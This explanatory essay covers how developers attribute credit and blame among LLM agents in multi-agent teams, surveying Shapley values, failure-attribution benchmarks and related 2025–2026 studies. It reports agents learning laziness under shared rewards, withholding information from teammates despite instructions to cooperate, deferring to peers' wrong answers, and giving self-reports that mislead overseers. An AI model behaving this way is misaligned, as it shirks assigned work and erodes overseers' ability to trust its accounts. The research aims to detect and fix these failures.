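A developer who scores agents only by how much the team's result drops when each is removed can't tell an idle agent from a hard-working one whose work duplicates another agent's, since both get 0. The Shapley value distinguishes them, but it gives each agent in a pair 30 whether one of them is superfluous or both are indispensable. The developer should drop an agent in the first case and keep both in the second, so it helps to calculate both the removal score and the Shapley value.

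To calculate the Shapley value exactly, a developer has to know what every possible group of agents would achieve, and each added agent doubles the number of groups. Six agents can form 64 groups, counting the empty one. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot runs swarms of up to 300 sub-agents, which could form more than 10⁹⁰ groups. A developer can estimate the Shapley value from a sample of the orders in which agents could join the team, but agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so even one group may need several runs.

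Unlike managers of people, developers can restart a team of agents from a saved point with one message removed and see how the result changes. Few researchers do this when they train agents. Of the 84 works that Zhang collected up to May 2026, 23 attached credit or some other training signal to individual agents, but only one explicitly estimated what would have happened without a particular message. Only half of the 84 were training methods, and the collection was not meant to be exhaustive.

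### An agent that stopped contributing

A developer can avoid these calculations by rewarding every agent for the team's result. In Holmström's theory, people work less hard under such a scheme because they dislike effort. AI agents can stop contributing even without such a dislike. In 2017, Peter Sunehag and colleagues described "lazy agents" in teams that learned simulated tasks from a shared reward. Once one agent had learned something useful, a second agent's experiments got in the first agent's way and lowered the team's score, so training discouraged the second agent from learning.

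Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in pairs of language-model agents that took turns on mathematics problems. A planning agent broke the problem down and monitored progress, and a reasoning agent did the calculations. Both used the same model with different instructions. Training rewarded only the final answer and applied that reward equally to every turn. Laziness appeared even though one might expect turn-taking to prevent it, since a blank reply leaves the next agent with less to work with.

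To measure a message's influence, the researchers stopped the model from attending to it and recorded how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents' messages mattered. After training on the shared reward, the reasoning agent had much less influence than the planner. The reasoning agent often sent blank messages or repeated the planner's, so the planner did nearly all the reasoning.

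The table shows the percentage of problems solved by versions based on a model with 7 billion parameters. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems, and the last column averages the scores on it and six other sets.

| | MATH500 | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, untrained | 75.0 | 50.2 |
| Two agents, trained on the shared reward | 74.4 | 52.0 |
| One agent, trained alone | 75.5 | 55.1 |
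| Two agents, revised training | 78.4 | 58.4 |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is a difference of three problems in 500, which could easily be chance. The averages are better evidence, and they show that training on the shared reward helped the pair somewhat, but that a single agent trained alone did better. Telling the trained pair to avoid trivial replies raised its MATH500 score only to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a term in the training rule that divides the effect of each conversation by its number of turns, to keep long conversations from dominating the training. If one conversation reaches the right answer in 2 turns and another in 4, each turn gets half of the conversation's weight in the first and a quarter in the second. Training therefore reinforces a reply in the shorter conversation twice as strongly. Early in training, conversations with lazy replies did have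 fewer turns.

The explanation works for successful conversations. For failed ones, the researchers say that training penalises the shorter conversation less, but the same division implies that it penalises the shorter one more, since each turn again carries more weight. The term therefore encourages short conversations only to the extent that they succeed. That may still be enough to cause laziness when the planner can solve many problems by itself.

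Removing the term reduced the laziness but did not end it, so the researchers also rewarded each message for its influence. To measure that influence, they deleted the message from the history, calculated how much this changed the probability of the next message, and averaged the result over messages with similar meanings in other conversations. Averaging keeps the score from depending on one choice of words or one line of argument. They also trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when it had gone wrong.

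All three changes seem to have helped. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder sets, the full method solved 52.3 percent of problems. The share fell to 47.9 percent with the division by turns restored, 45.3 percent without the reward for influence and 50.6 percent without restarts.

The "Shapley-inspired" measure differs from the Shapley value in that it tracks how much a message changes the next one. A misleading message can change the next one a lot, so an agent trained on this measure could learn to be influential without being useful. The reward for correct answers discourages this if it carries enough weight.

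This laziness was free-riding only in a loose sense. Neither agent kept anything for itself by doing less, and penalizing the reasoning agent would have penalized the same model that did the planning. A developer could have seen the blank replies in the log, but had to examine the training rule to find out why training favored them.

### Withholding, repeating and deferring

An agent may also contribute little because it ignores its teammates' requests. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested this in a game where agents lost nothing by helping. Ten agents running the same model each held different pieces of information, needed pieces from the others to complete tasks, and kept any piece they sent. The researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks over 20 rounds by always asking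 for pieces, answering requests and submitting tasks.

A low score could mean that agents refused to help, or that they were bad at asking for what they needed and submitting finished tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, the agents still had to decide whether to answer them. When the system answered every request truthfully, the agents only had to ask and submit. The scores below are percentages of what the simple program achieved.

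| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost as well as the program when replies were guaranteed, so its agents were able to play well. In the ordinary game, they submitted only 45 percent of the tasks for which they held all the pieces. Someone with only that game's log might have concluded that they had trouble finishing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents had the reverse problem. They answered requests but were poor at making them or at submitting tasks.

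The figures for o3-mini are harder to explain. In the ordinary game, its agents answered 95 percent of requests and completed half of the possible tasks, but they completed only 17 percent of them when the system made the requests automatically. Automating the requests must have changed how the agents responded, perhaps because there were many more requests, so the 17 percent may not reflect their usual willingness to help.

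Because the agents saved nothing by withholding information, this was not free-riding, though it might look the same to a teammate waiting for a reply. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled with the procedure. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores did not rise consistently with general ability, so the results are weak evidence of how a newer model would behave.

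Some agents work hard but add nothing because they duplicate other agents' work. To calculate how many independent agents a team is equivalent to, Bertalanič and Fortuna use a formula statisticians developed for surveys of people who resemble one another.

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Let ρ measure how closely agents' answers agree, from 0 if they answer independently to 1 if they always agree. For debating copies of one small model, ρ was about 0.85 on hard multiple-choice questions. Ten such agents are equivalent to 1.16 independent ones, and thirty are equivalent to 1.17. Mixing models from three companies lowered ρ to 0.54, which makes thirty agents equivalent to 1.8 independent ones.

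A low effective number means that most of the agents are dispensable, not that their answers are bad, since agents also agree when they are all correct. If any one of thirty agents could earn the team's 60 alone, removal would credit each with 0, and the Shapley value would credit each with 2. Penalising the agents for these low figures would be pointless, and the developer should instead use fewer agents or more varied ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that tests with up to five agents predicted the effective size of teams of thirty with an average error of 5 to 12 percent, depending on the model, so a developer can detect this redundancy with a small test.

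An agent may also do its own work and then submit someone else's answer, as GPT-5.4 often did when Shehata and Li told it what simulated peers had concluded. They call this a bystander effect, but the mere presence of others usually made little difference. In eight of nine combinations of model and task material, mentioning one peer who expressed no opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the large drops in accuracy came when the instructions claimed that two or more peers had agreed on a wrong answer. The instructions always contained that wrong answer, but without any peers the models adopted it in at most 2 percent of runs.

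In Darley and Latané's experiment, students hesitated merely because others could also have acted. GPT-5.4 hesitated mostly when it read that others had agreed, so a developer could reduce this problem by having agents submit their answers before they see anyone else's.

Shehata and Li's results also show why a thin record of reasoning is weak evidence of low effort. They scored how much of the relevant evidence GPT-5.4 cited in its reasoning. Working without peers on material from the GAIA tasks, it scored about 0.2 out of 1 but got every answer right, so it had evidently done work that it did not write down.

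### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails, a developer may only want to know whose mistake to correct. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can find the decisive error and the agent that made it. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 teams of agents. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the benchmark uses the earliest.

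Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and labelling the decisive errors. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels and settled those by discussion. The labels are therefore informed opinions about what would have happened without those errors.

Choosing the earliest error is also a convention. Suppose one agent supplies a wrong figure and a reviewer, whose only job is to catch such errors, approves it. Correcting either step would have made the run succeed, so under the benchmark's rule the agent that supplied the figure is responsible, even if the developer would do better to fix the reviewer. Similarly, if six authors notice a misprint and none of them calls the printer, whoever noticed it first is responsible. The rule helps even less when every agent has completed its assigned part, as in the sepsis programs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, because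 the failure may lie in how the manager divided the work.

Accuracy on the benchmark has improved considerably since 2025. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave recent models logs and simply asked them to identify the failing step. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, developed a method that first selects the relevant parts of a log. They also tested it on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 much longer logs, averaging 156 steps.

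| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

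The rows are not strictly comparable. Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task, whereas the 2025 figures are averages of results with and without it. Judging by the percentages for Opus 5, Zheng and colleagues also seem to have used only 28 long logs, so the result on a single log would change a percentage by almost 4 points.

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than finding the step that caused it, partly because one agent may send dozens of messages. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compares is better at identifying the agent than the step. On the long logs, Opus 5 pointed to the wrong step in more than half of the cases where it named the right agent. A developer who acted on those answers would often change the right agent to fix a step that hadn't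 caused the failure.

Suppose a team has five agents and false accusations are spread equally among the four that did not cause the failure. In failed runs, an accuracy of 69.6 percent gives a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.08 for each of the other agents. If the agents responded to penalties and slacking always caused a failure, a fine of 1.6 times the gain from slacking would be enough to deter it. But developers usually want to repair agents rather than fine them, and about three in ten repairs would go to an agent that had not caused the failure.

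Luo and colleagues' method selects steps by working backwards from the final result, following assignments between agents and looking for distinctive numbers and phrases that recur in earlier messages. The model is then given the selected steps in detail and an outline of the rest. On LongRCA, GLM-5.3-Flash found the right step in 23.6 percent of logs with this method, compared with 19.3 percent when it was given every step in full, which took more than twice as much text. A longer record can therefore make the cause harder to find. Even with this method, only 36 percent of the answers were within five steps of the labelled error.

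A model's internal activity may reveal the failing step more reliably than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small models as they read the logs. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, the classifier found the failing step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3 percent. They conclude that the model has the information but fails to express it. However, the classifier had been trained on labelled examples and the model had not, so some of the classifier's advantage may come from learning where these teams tend to go wrong.

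Researchers have also tried to get more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), they built a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. They therefore know that the inserted error caused the failure. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these cases still have more than one acceptable answer. An inserted error in an otherwise sound run may also be easier to find than the causes of an ordinary failure. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run may contain other poor steps besides the one marked decisive.

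All of these benchmarks contain only failed runs, so they never include an agent that contributes nothing to a successful run, such as the reasoning agent whose planner solved the problem alone. To find such an agent, a developer would have to examine successful runs too, for example by removing agents one at a time.

### Asking the agents

It would be much easier to ask each agent what it had contributed. People's own accounts are unreliable, since they report little loafing even when experiments show it. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared what agents said about responsibility with how they behaved in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* They paired 800 agents, all running Llama-3.3-70B, in a foraging game that 764 people had played earlier. Both partners chose how far to venture towards larger rewards and a more dangerous predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices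 and shared the outcome, and each partner then divided the credit or blame.

Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, though the bias was smaller in agents. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests showed less of this bias (correlation −0.25). The correlation was weaker among agents (−0.15), and when Okada and colleagues adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were, it shrank to −0.04, which could be due to chance. They warn that overseers who rely on agents' own reports could get a misleading picture of how a team works.

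Like people, however, the agents accepted more responsibility in their statements when they had made the riskier choice. Their statements didn't reveal how much weight they gave to their partner's interests, and people's statements reveal this only weakly. The experiment covered one model and measured compromise, not effort, so it doesn't show that an agent would lie about skipping a check. But it does give developers a reason to compare agents' statements with their actions before trusting the statements.

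### Records without anyone to answer for them

Tracing a contribution also becomes harder when people work through AI agents. Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, argue that records alone do not create accountability. If an author develops an argument in conversation with a chatbot, a complete log shows every prompt and reply, but it may not show whether the central idea was hers or whether she could defend it. The paper cites research in which people often could not remember whether they or an AI had written a text, especially when both had worked on it.

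Their paper is a proposal for a workshop. They planned to give groups a finished report, its drafts and a full log of the AI's involvement, and to ask who had the main idea, whose view prevailed in a disagreement and who should answer for a false claim. They predicted that the log would not settle these questions, but they would write the material themselves, so the prediction is not evidence of how often real logs fail. Imteyaz and colleagues also accept that records work well when contributions remain separate, as when an AI only corrects grammar.

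In a team made up entirely of AI agents, their argument applies less to the causes of a result, because a developer can rerun the work with one contribution missing. It still applies to the standard for judging that contribution. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes a log that lets an investigator replay a decision from one that lets her judge whether the decision was appropriate. To judge that, she needs to know what information the agent should have had and when it should have asked for help. Someone, usually the person who set up the team, has to have decided both.

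An editor working with human authors can ask each of them to defend her section in front of the others, which provides evidence that no log contains. An author who had a chatbot write her section could have a complete record of the process and still be unable to explain why the section's argument holds.
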